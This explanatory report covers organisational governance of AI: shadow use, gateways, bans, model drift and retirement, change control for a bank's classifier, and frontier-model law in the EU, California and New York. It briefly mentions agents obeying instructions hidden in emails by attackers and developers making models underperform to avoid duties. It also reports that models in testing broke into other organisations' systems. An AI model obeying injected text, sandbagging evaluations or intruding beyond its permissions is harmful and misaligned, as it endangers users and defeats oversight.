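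The next step is to give staff approved tools that meet their needs, and there is good evidence that many employers haven't. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that Lenovo's respondents often said they received neither tools nor training. Journal of Accountancy reports that approved tools commonly fall short of what staff need.

But supplying an approved tool doesn't stop staff from using others. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70 per cent of those who used AI for work used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools from their employer, so at least 12 per cent used both. A study from MIT, covered by Fortune (2025), found that 40 per cent of companies had bought official subscriptions while staff at over 90 per cent regularly used personal tools, so at least three companies in ten had both. That study drew on interviews with 52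 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, which is too few to give exact shares. An approved tool probably reduces shadow use, but these surveys didn't compare the same workplace before and after it got one.

### Gateways, permissions and data rules

A gateway is a server between an organisation's software and the models it uses. Staff and their tools send their requests to the gateway. It checks who sent each request, can block or remove confidential data, passes the request to an approved model and keeps a log. This gives the organisation one place to cut off access to a model or look up what someone sent.

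A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. AI use on a personal phone bypasses it, as does a model running on a laptop. AI features built into other software usually bypass it too, because the supplier contacts the model from its own servers. Even an agent set up to use the gateway can stop doing so, since most agents let the user redirect requests by changing one setting. Blocking direct connections to known AI services closes some of these gaps, but a blocklist will miss relays under unfamiliar names. The best evidence for this kind of control is indirect. Eindhoven discovered its leak by examining traffic, which shows that records can expose a problem, but the files had already left by then.

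The organisation can limit agents' permissions by stopping staff from connecting outside apps to work accounts, or by giving an approved agent its own account with access to one folder instead of everything its user can open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which determines what data an agent may reach, from action control, which determines what it may do at the moment it tries to act. An agent that books travel might be free to read a calendar but need a person's approval for any payment above £200. The hospital lobby also relies on a person's approval, because somebody has to let the note-taker in.

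Permissions can't protect data that has already left the organisation's systems. The Ontario physician's calendar was private, and no setting at the hospital could have kept Otter.ai out of it. Approvals also lose their value if they come so often that people click through them. An agent can also do harm within its limits, for example by following instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. Canale and Soulis report that this happens in a substantial share of cases in some benchmarks. An agent that can read the mailbox but not send from it will do less damage when this happens. That follows from how permissions work, but there is little evidence of how well organisations keep permissions narrow once staff start asking for more.

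Data rules set out what information people may enter into which tools. Under the Ontario hospital's rule, entering patient information into an unapproved tool is a privacy breach, and individuals can be fined up to $200,000. Such a rule costs little and applies where software controls can't reach, including on employees' personal phones. But it has to be in place before a mistake happens, and the privacy training the physician completed in 2021 and 2022 did not mention AI.

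Some employees evidently know their company's AI rules and still break them. In 1Password's survey, 37 per cent of respondents did not always follow their company's AI policy, and the 44 per cent who admitted breaking one in the Melbourne and KPMG study must have known it existed. Rules can correct the ignorance that Westhoeve blames for the Eindhoven leak, but they do less about the convenience of unapproved tools, so they work better alongside an approved tool that is just as easy to open.

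### Whether bans push use out of sight

Many people in the field think banning AI tools backfires. They argue that staff who rely on a chatbot will switch to their phones, where the employer can neither see the use nor correct it. This is partly why Canale and Soulis designed their detector to show users a notice instead of blocking the agent. They also cite a mathematical model of "bring your own AI" in which prohibition leaves almost as much risk as doing very little. That result follows from the model's assumptions about staff, so it helps explain the argument but does little to test it.

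A case in the Australian state of Victoria comes close to a real test, which would measure AI use in a workplace before and after a ban. A child protection worker there had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences (OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*). A review of the worker's unit found 100 cases over one year with signs that ChatGPT might have been used to draft documents. According to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*, network records showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13 per cent of the department, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023.

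The state's information commissioner ordered the department to block such tools for child protection staff. The order was to run for two years from 5 November 2024, as Cyber Daily reported, and allowed for exceptions. The department also had to scan regularly for new tools and block them (Simpson Grierson's *Workplace use of GenAI breaches privacy laws*).

The department's records can't show whether the block worked, because visits to ChatGPT from office computers would fall to nothing whether staff had stopped using it or had switched to their phones. Only a measure that includes private devices, such as an anonymous survey, could distinguish the two, and the evidence from Victoria does not include one.

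The surveys partly support the argument: people do hide their use of AI, but they also hide it where it isn't banned. In a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52 per cent of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, possibly because they feared looking replaceable. The Cybernews figures raise a bigger problem for a ban, because if nine in ten senior managers use unapproved tools, the people who would have to enforce the ban are also the most likely to break it.

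But moving to a phone takes more effort for some tasks than for others. Staff can ask a chatbot for a politer way to refuse a request as easily on a phone as on a laptop, but sending it a 12,000-row spreadsheet is harder if the file is on a work system that restricts transfers. A block on office computers should therefore prevent large uploads more effectively than short questions, and large uploads caused the harm at Eindhoven and in New South Wales. The same block would be less effective in child protection, where a few typed sentences can identify a child.

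On this evidence, a ban without an alternative is a poor choice for ordinary office work, mainly because staff would lose a useful tool and the employer would lose its logs. Such a ban is easier to defend for a small group handling very sensitive records. Eindhoven blocked the public websites but kept Copilot available, so staff could still use AI for tasks such as summarising reports. An employer that does the same could survey staff anonymously before the block about what they use and on which devices, then repeat the survey six months later.

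## How organisations keep control when models change

An employer that approves one AI tool and blocks the rest, as Eindhoven did with Copilot, still doesn't control the model behind the approved tool. The vendor that hosts the model can replace it with a newer version, retire it, tighten its filters or change the software that runs it. Any of these changes can alter the tool's answers after the customer has tested it.

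Customers can partly protect themselves by pinning a version, which means requesting the model by a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of a general name that the vendor can point at a newer model. Pinning prevents a planned replacement until the vendor retires the version, but it doesn't guarantee that the model behaves the same way every day.

### How much models change in service

The best-known study of changing models, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51.1 per cent, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost all of them composite, so it did about as well as chance. It had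 also stopped working through the problem step by step, although the prompt asked it to. The fall therefore reflects a change in how the model responded at least as much as a loss of mathematical skill, but a product that relied on the earlier responses would have broken in either case.

OpenAI offered those two versions under separate dates, so customers could tell them apart. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes that nobody had announced. They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each one the letter "x" and asked for a single token in reply, together with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the chances the model gave to its likeliest next tokens). These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared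 averages over two neighbouring periods of 24 requests:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a_i* − *b_i*|

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and *a_i* and *b_i* are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods. The researchers flagged a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models. A hosting company can compress an open-weight model or change the software around it, so customers can only be sure it stays the same if they run their own copy. One host, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it made changes regularly but could not share details. The method can't distinguish a change to the model from a change to the software, and only 23 per cent of the working endpoints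 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supply the numbers it needs. But it costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, so customers have little reason not to use it where it works.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that pinned closed models can change too, but it is thin. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o as the judge in an experiment on AI agents. All eight runs in May showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none. The paper infers that OpenAI must have silently updated the model, but a result of exactly zero in all eight June runs could also come from a fault in the experiment's software. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same dated version between June and December 2025 and detected no change.

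*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August. In August, the order of the options influenced the model's answers roughly half as much as in June, while a bias linked to the wording of the question was unchanged. The model also began refusing to answer two veterinary questions. A customer who tested only for the wording bias would have missed both changes.

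Model names without a date carry a more obvious risk. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

Models can also change by accident. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's own account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests. No contract or version number would have prevented that, so customers have to keep testing even a pinned model.

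### How much notice vendors give

Even a model that never changes will eventually disappear. The minimum periods below come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Service | Stated minimum notice | Notice in a recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, general models | 6 months | GPT-5: 6 months |
| OpenAI's API, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | gpt-image-2: 3 months |
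| OpenAI's API, preview models | Much shorter, for example 2 weeks | gpt-5.5-cyber-preview: about 3 months |
| Anthropic's API, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |

These minimums are not guarantees. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum for general models, without publishing a reason. Anthropic gave between 62 and 189 days' notice in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement it announced in 2026.

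Google's cloud documentation for its Gemini 2 models sets no minimum notice period for retiring a model. Google announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before that date. On the Gemini API, a separate service, Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash in October 2026 and now automatically sends requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This keeps customers' products running, but on a model they may never have tested. Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, which is more disruptive but alerts customers to the change.

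Notice also depends on where the customer buys the model. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude, and Anthropic tells customers who use cloud platforms not to rely on it to email them about retirements. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asks why that model had a retirement date on one Google service but not on another. People who use a finished app may get much less notice. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, although business customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions.

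Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after the date in its full name and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. A hospital that began a six-month procurement on the day either model came out would have six to eight months to use it before having to test another.

### Change control for a bank's complaint classifier

Software engineers manage changes like these through change control, which keeps a new version out of service until it passes agreed tests. Chishti and colleagues adapt this to hosted models with written rules for acceptable behaviour, tests grouped by risk, and a gate that blocks an update if any group fails.

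Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to route 1,000 complaints a week to the right teams. Misrouting a complaint about fees causes a delay, but misrouting a report of fraud could cost a customer their savings. The bank first records exactly what it has approved, including the dated model name, the prompt, the settings, the filters and any documents the model consults. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) shows why the documents matter. The owner of a financial advice chatbot rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks. Over that period, the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent, although the model had not changed.

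The bank then needs a test set. It could take 1,000 past complaints, remove the names and have experienced staff agree on the correct category for each. Fraud reports are rare, so the bank would include 200 of them. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set and a fresh one. The bank could therefore also test each update on 200 recent complaints, in case customers have started writing about a scam that the older complaints don't mention.

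Each category needs its own pass mark, because an average can hide a serious loss. For example, an update could raise the number of complaints sorted correctly from 940 to 950 by fixing 30 errors on fee complaints while introducing 20 on fraud reports. Pass marks also have to allow for chance. A pass mark of 98 per cent on 200 fraud reports allows four misses, but a model that is right 98 per cent of the time in the long run would still miss five or more in about 37 per cent of such tests. Chishti and colleagues list the choice of pass marks as an unsolved problem, and they chose their own by intuition.

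Comparing the two versions complaint by complaint gives the bank more information than comparing their scores. *RADE* defines drift as the share of requests that get a different outcome after an update:

*D* = Pr[*g_t*(*x*) ≠ *g_t+1*(*x*)]

Here *g_t*(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* produces for request *x*. In the bank's example, 50 of the 1,000 complaints change between right and wrong, so *D* is at least 5 per cent, and staff know which complaints to read. Some of these differences may be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, in the 2023 ChatGPT study, repeated runs of a single version differed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7 per cent in another. The bank should therefore first run the old version twice to measure how much its outcomes vary without an update.

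The bank should run the tests before every update and also on a schedule, since the model can change without notice. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that monitoring only for system errors and delays will miss drift. A misfiled complaint produces neither. The paper also treats changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of update. If the bank tries the new model with the old prompt first, it can tell which of the two caused a problem.

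After the tests, the bank could have the new version sort every complaint for a week without acting on the results. If one in 20 complaints concerns fraud, this would cover about 50 fraud reports at no risk to customers. The bank would learn less from the common approach of giving the new version 5 per cent of the live work, because those 50 complaints a week would include only two or three fraud reports, far too few to judge by. After the trial week, it could move the live work across in steps.

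The bank also needs to be able to return to the old version, but vendors limit how long that version stays available. If the vendor gives 60 days' notice, testing takes two weeks and the staged release takes four, the bank has 18 days after the release in which it can still switch back. After that, it can only fall back on another model that has already passed its tests, or on staff who sort complaints by hand.

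Little evidence exists yet on how well this procedure works. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models, by hand through the web interface. They found regressions that an overall score would hide, such as models that wrote sound database code but got worse at producing data in the required format. In one case, a function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The trial shows that targeted tests can find problems, but the researchers did not measure whether the gates prevented any harm.

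### The yearly testing load

Most of the cost is staff time. Each update would take the bank's staff 40 hours, assuming they spend 10 hours sorting the 200 fresh complaints (three minutes each), 6 hours reading about 70 changed answers, 16 hours adjusting the prompt and retesting, and 8 hours approving and supervising the release.

| Systems the bank runs | Two updates a year | Twelve updates a year |
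|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 hours | 480 hours |
| 20 | 1,600 hours | 9,600 hours |

If a full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year, 20 systems need one person when there are two updates a year and six people when there are twelve. The hours are only illustrative, but staffing needs would rise sixfold for any fixed amount of work per update.

The bank can partly choose how many updates it makes. If it pins a version that stays available for at least a year, it can skip most new releases and make only one or two updates. The older model would hardly matter for sorting complaints but could matter for finding security flaws. An organisation is more likely to face twelve updates if it adopts every new model or uses a model name that the vendor keeps pointing at new versions.

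### Why human review becomes the bottleneck

A computer can sort 1,200 test complaints quickly, but a person still has to read the ones that were sorted differently from before. Software companies already face this limit because AI has made code much faster to write than to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in the tenth month. The researchers credit AI with raising output to at least 1.5 times the earlier level, but can't tell how much of the remaining increase it caused.

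The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more changes than before, but they could not keep up. The total number of changes more than tripled, and the share without human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so roughly nine times as many changes got no human review.

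The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. This supports automated review, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may get different results.

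Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 80 per cent of pull requests (proposed code changes) without traces of AI got a human review, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to under 30 per cent.

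He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. For example, the bank could have staff read every changed fraud classification but only a sample of changed fee complaints.

### Dependence on a few vendors

A bank that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to sort its complaints would find the model harder to replace than a bank that only wrote a prompt. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. It closed its self-service fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to create new fine-tuned models there either. The bank can take its training examples to another vendor, but not the fine-tuned model, which stays on OpenAI's servers. It would have to train a replacement elsewhere or try to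 get the same results with a prompt, and then repeat its tests.

Vendors also withdraw the tools and settings around a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its model-testing tool and directed customers to another product. In October, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from the newest version of its API. Software that still sends the setting to that version gets an error. A bank can reduce the work of switching by keeping its test set, prompts and past results in its own systems.

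At a conference of the accountancy body ICAEW, the auditor Franki Hackett warned against relying too heavily on vendors in a market with only "a few foundation players working at the top". Christopher Thomas of the Alan Turing Institute said in the same discussion that customers can do little to examine foundation models and so have to trust their providers more (ICAEW, *Assuring AI foundation models*, 2025). These are expert opinions, but the retirement schedules support part of Hackett's concern, since one vendor's decision to retire a model can force many customers to migrate at the same time.

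A second vendor helps only if its failures are independent of the first vendor's. In that case, if each service is down for one hour in a thousand, both will be down together for one hour in a million. If both rent servers from the same cloud company, a fault there could stop both at once. Using the same model through two clouds protects against a server failure but not against a flaw in the model. The bank would also have to keep testing both alternatives, which could nearly double its testing.

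Contracts can cover some of what the published policies leave out. The bank could ask for notice of changes to filters and serving software, as well as of model retirements. It could require logs that identify the exact version behind every answer, so it can trace a run of misfiled complaints to an update. An audit clause could give the bank and its regulator access to the vendor's test results. The most useful exit term is continued access to the old model while the bank tests a new one. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. If a vendor broke such a promise, compensation would not restore access to a retired model. A large bank can also negotiate these terms more easily than a small software firm can.

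### What the standards ask for

Two general frameworks set out how an organisation should manage these risks. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. At the bank, these would mean naming someone who can stop an update, describing how the classifier could hurt customers, testing it, and acting on the results. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to oversee its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

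Both frameworks specify processes and leave the technical details open, as Paul and Nandy note, so an organisation can follow either one and still choose poor tests or set the pass mark too low. Hackett gave a similar warning about ISO 27001, an information security standard. A company may feel safe because it holds the certificate and buys from Microsoft, but its safety depends on how it has set up the model in its own systems.

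Banks have had more specific guidance for longer. In SR 11-7, issued in 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, monitor them in use and have people independent of the developers validate them. They also asked banks to apply the guidance to models bought from vendors and to plan for losing access to one. The guidance fits the complaint classifier well, except that validators can inspect much less of a hosted foundation model than of a credit-scoring formula, so they have to rely more on testing its answers.

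It is hard to tell whether adopting any of these frameworks reduces incidents. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt a voluntary standard, so adopters might have fewer incidents even without it. Organisations that monitor their systems better may report more incidents because they notice more. A convincing study would follow similar organisations before and after adoption and count incidents the same way throughout.

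### Automated compliance checks

Software can take over part of this work. Paul and Nandy turned the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 43 checks that run before and after each release. The Act demands an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number, so the tool makes the organisation declare one:

*τ* = max(*τ_floor*, *τ_baseline* − *δ*)

The pass mark *τ* is the robustness the provider claimed in its documentation (*τ_baseline*) minus the largest fall the organisation will tolerate (*δ*), but never less than a minimum for the field (*τ_floor*). If the provider claimed 94 per cent, the organisation tolerates a fall of 3 points and the minimum is 90 per cent, the pass mark is 91 per cent. An auditor can then see how the organisation set the pass mark and dispute it.

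Paul and Nandy tried the tool on the financial advice chatbot and on a system that writes marketing text. It reproduced all 12 problems that human auditors had found, eight in the chatbot and four in the marketing system. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, which at twelve updates a year would be 216 hours instead of 864. But people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures, so automation saved time on collecting evidence and left most of the judgement to staff.

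The researchers tested their own tool on only two systems, and matching the auditors' findings doesn't show that it would catch problems the auditors had missed. Its verdicts also depend on the numbers people choose. The tool flagged the chatbot's owner for checking only 50 of 12,000 answers a day, or 0.4 per cent. But if 5 per cent of answers were faulty, a random sample of 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one faulty answer. That sample would be large enough to reveal a problem, but too small to measure the fault rate accurately.

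The checks themselves need change control. Paul and Nandy built them for the high-risk rules that EU lawmakers have since postponed. When the official technical standards are published, someone will have to revise the pass marks and retest the checks.

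## Legal duties on model developers

A bank can test the model behind its complaint classifier and refuse an update, but neither it nor the vendor's other customers can retrain the model. The European Union, California and New York have therefore placed legal duties directly on the companies that train foundation models.

Regulators can at least find the model developers. Cen and colleagues' map of the supply chain started from 36 model providers and ended with thousands of connected organisations. Developers can also afford thorough testing. Suppose it costs $1 million to test whether a model can help build biological weapons. For a developer that has spent $300 million on training, the test adds a third of one per cent to that cost. If a thousand customers each ran the test on the same model, they would spend $1 billion in total to learn what one test could have shown. When the developer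 of a hosted model corrects a fault, the correction can reach every product that uses the model, including those whose makers never knew about the fault.

These arguments are stronger for some risks than for others. A model that can help build a weapon can do so in almost any product, so it makes sense to deal with that ability before release. They are weaker for an error such as a discharge letter that leaves out an allergy, because the cause may lie in the hospital's records, the system prompt or the model, and the developer never sees the letter. A correction also doesn't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

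### Two compute thresholds in the AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. This is the company that develops the model, or has another company develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission, companies based outside the EU can also be providers, and a model can reach the market through an API, a download or an app.

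The Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do, which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use a simpler indicator. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model above this threshold is not general-purpose if its abilities are too narrow, such as one that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still count if it has an unusually wide range of skills.

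The Commission chose training compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. A common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the first threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the second, 10^25.

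The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

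| Model | What its developer has to do |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there |
| General-purpose, under a free and open-source licence | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
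| With systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties in the first row, plus evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse |

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, it can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

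The exemption for open models is based on the idea that published weights already provide transparency. To qualify, a developer must offer the model free of charge, let anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. A model with a restrictive licence, such as Kimi K3, would probably not qualify. The Commission's reasoning is only partly right, because the open releases that Mozilla checked lacked full information about their training data. The training-data summary that every developer must still provide may fill some of that gap.

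### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the code can show compliance by following it. Under the safety chapter, signatories agree to write down in advance how much risk they will accept and how they will measure it, and then to report on each model before release. The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

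Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta still has the same legal duties, but it has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. It can also expect more requests for information than the signatories, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

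### How California and New York compare

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the act closer to California's law, and Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Both laws apply to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

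| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
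| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

In both states, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but they must still publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents to the state. California also protects employees who report dangers. New York requires large developers to register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes'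 *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The state laws cover fewer dangers than the EU's AI Act. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that treats thousands of loan applicants unfairly would not meet this definition, although it might threaten fundamental rights under the AI Act.

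The penalties differ even more. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in the EU and up to $1 million for a first violation in New York. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports a $3 million penalty for repeat violations, but the law firm Morrison Foerster mentions only the $1 million cap. Either sum is small for a company above the revenue threshold, so the state laws probably depend more on publicity and on the risk of being caught breaking a published promise. But New York and California both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so the public may never see the most embarrassing evidence.

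### What compute catches and what it misses

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists, from the number of chips it has booked and for how long. It can therefore warn a regulator months before anyone could test the model. The figure is also harder to dispute than a claim about how capable or dangerous a model is.

More models exceed a fixed training-compute threshold every year. GPT-4 was the first known model above 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. Developers announced about two a month in 2024. Even at that pace, the total would have passed 60 by December 2026. This estimate is rough because many developers no longer disclose their compute and several products can come from the same original training run.

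Smaller companies are also crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost roughly $50 million, so 10^25 FLOP cost about $25 million at the time. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same amount would cost about $6 million four years later. A well-funded start-up could then afford to train a model that crosses the threshold, which only the richest laboratories could afford before.

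Yet some very capable models, such as DeepSeek-R1, fall below the compute threshold. DeepSeek has published enough about R1's underlying model to estimate the compute used to train it. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, and the later training in reasoning added comparatively little. Because R1 also has a permissive licence, DeepSeek would probably owe only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the Commission designated the model.

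Distillation also adds very little to the computation counted towards the threshold. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion parameters on ten billion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 0.02 per cent of the threshold. Counting the computation that produced the answers would add a little more, but the stronger model's training would still count towards another company's total.

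A training-compute threshold also doesn't count the compute a model uses after training. In the AI Security Institute's tests, agents did better when they could process more tokens, but the training compute of their underlying models, and therefore the models' legal status, stayed the same.

The Commission accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the best measure available. It says it will keep looking for alternatives that are easy to apply, especially for small companies.

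### Capability, company size or number of users

A trigger based on capability would measure the danger most directly. The institute's Zero Energy network clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP could not have done so, because both models are very likely above it. But a capability trigger needs a finished model and a good test, and the test can take months to build. The result also depends on how many tokens the testers can afford. If a high score brought costly duties, a developer would have a reason to make its model perform poorly.

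Revenue is easier to verify, and it identifies companies that can pay for safety work. The first version of New York's law used the cost of training compute to decide which developers to cover. The legislature replaced this with the $500 million revenue test, according to *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026). But a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it has any revenue. California and New York partly avoid this problem by using revenue only to decide how much a frontier developer has to do.

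The number of users indicates how far a fault could spread. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act also lets the Commission consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. But nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run themselves. A model can also cause harm before release, when it has no customers. In summer 2026, models still in testing broke into other organisations' systems.

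Compute is therefore most useful for deciding who has to report to a regulator and run tests, because that decision has to come early. The test results are a better basis for deciding which precautions the developer should take. The AI Act works roughly like this, since a developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Designation is the weak point, because the Commission has to notice an efficient model like R1 before it can designate it, and a company below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission.

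### The first enforcement of the AI Act

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this option to EU competition law.

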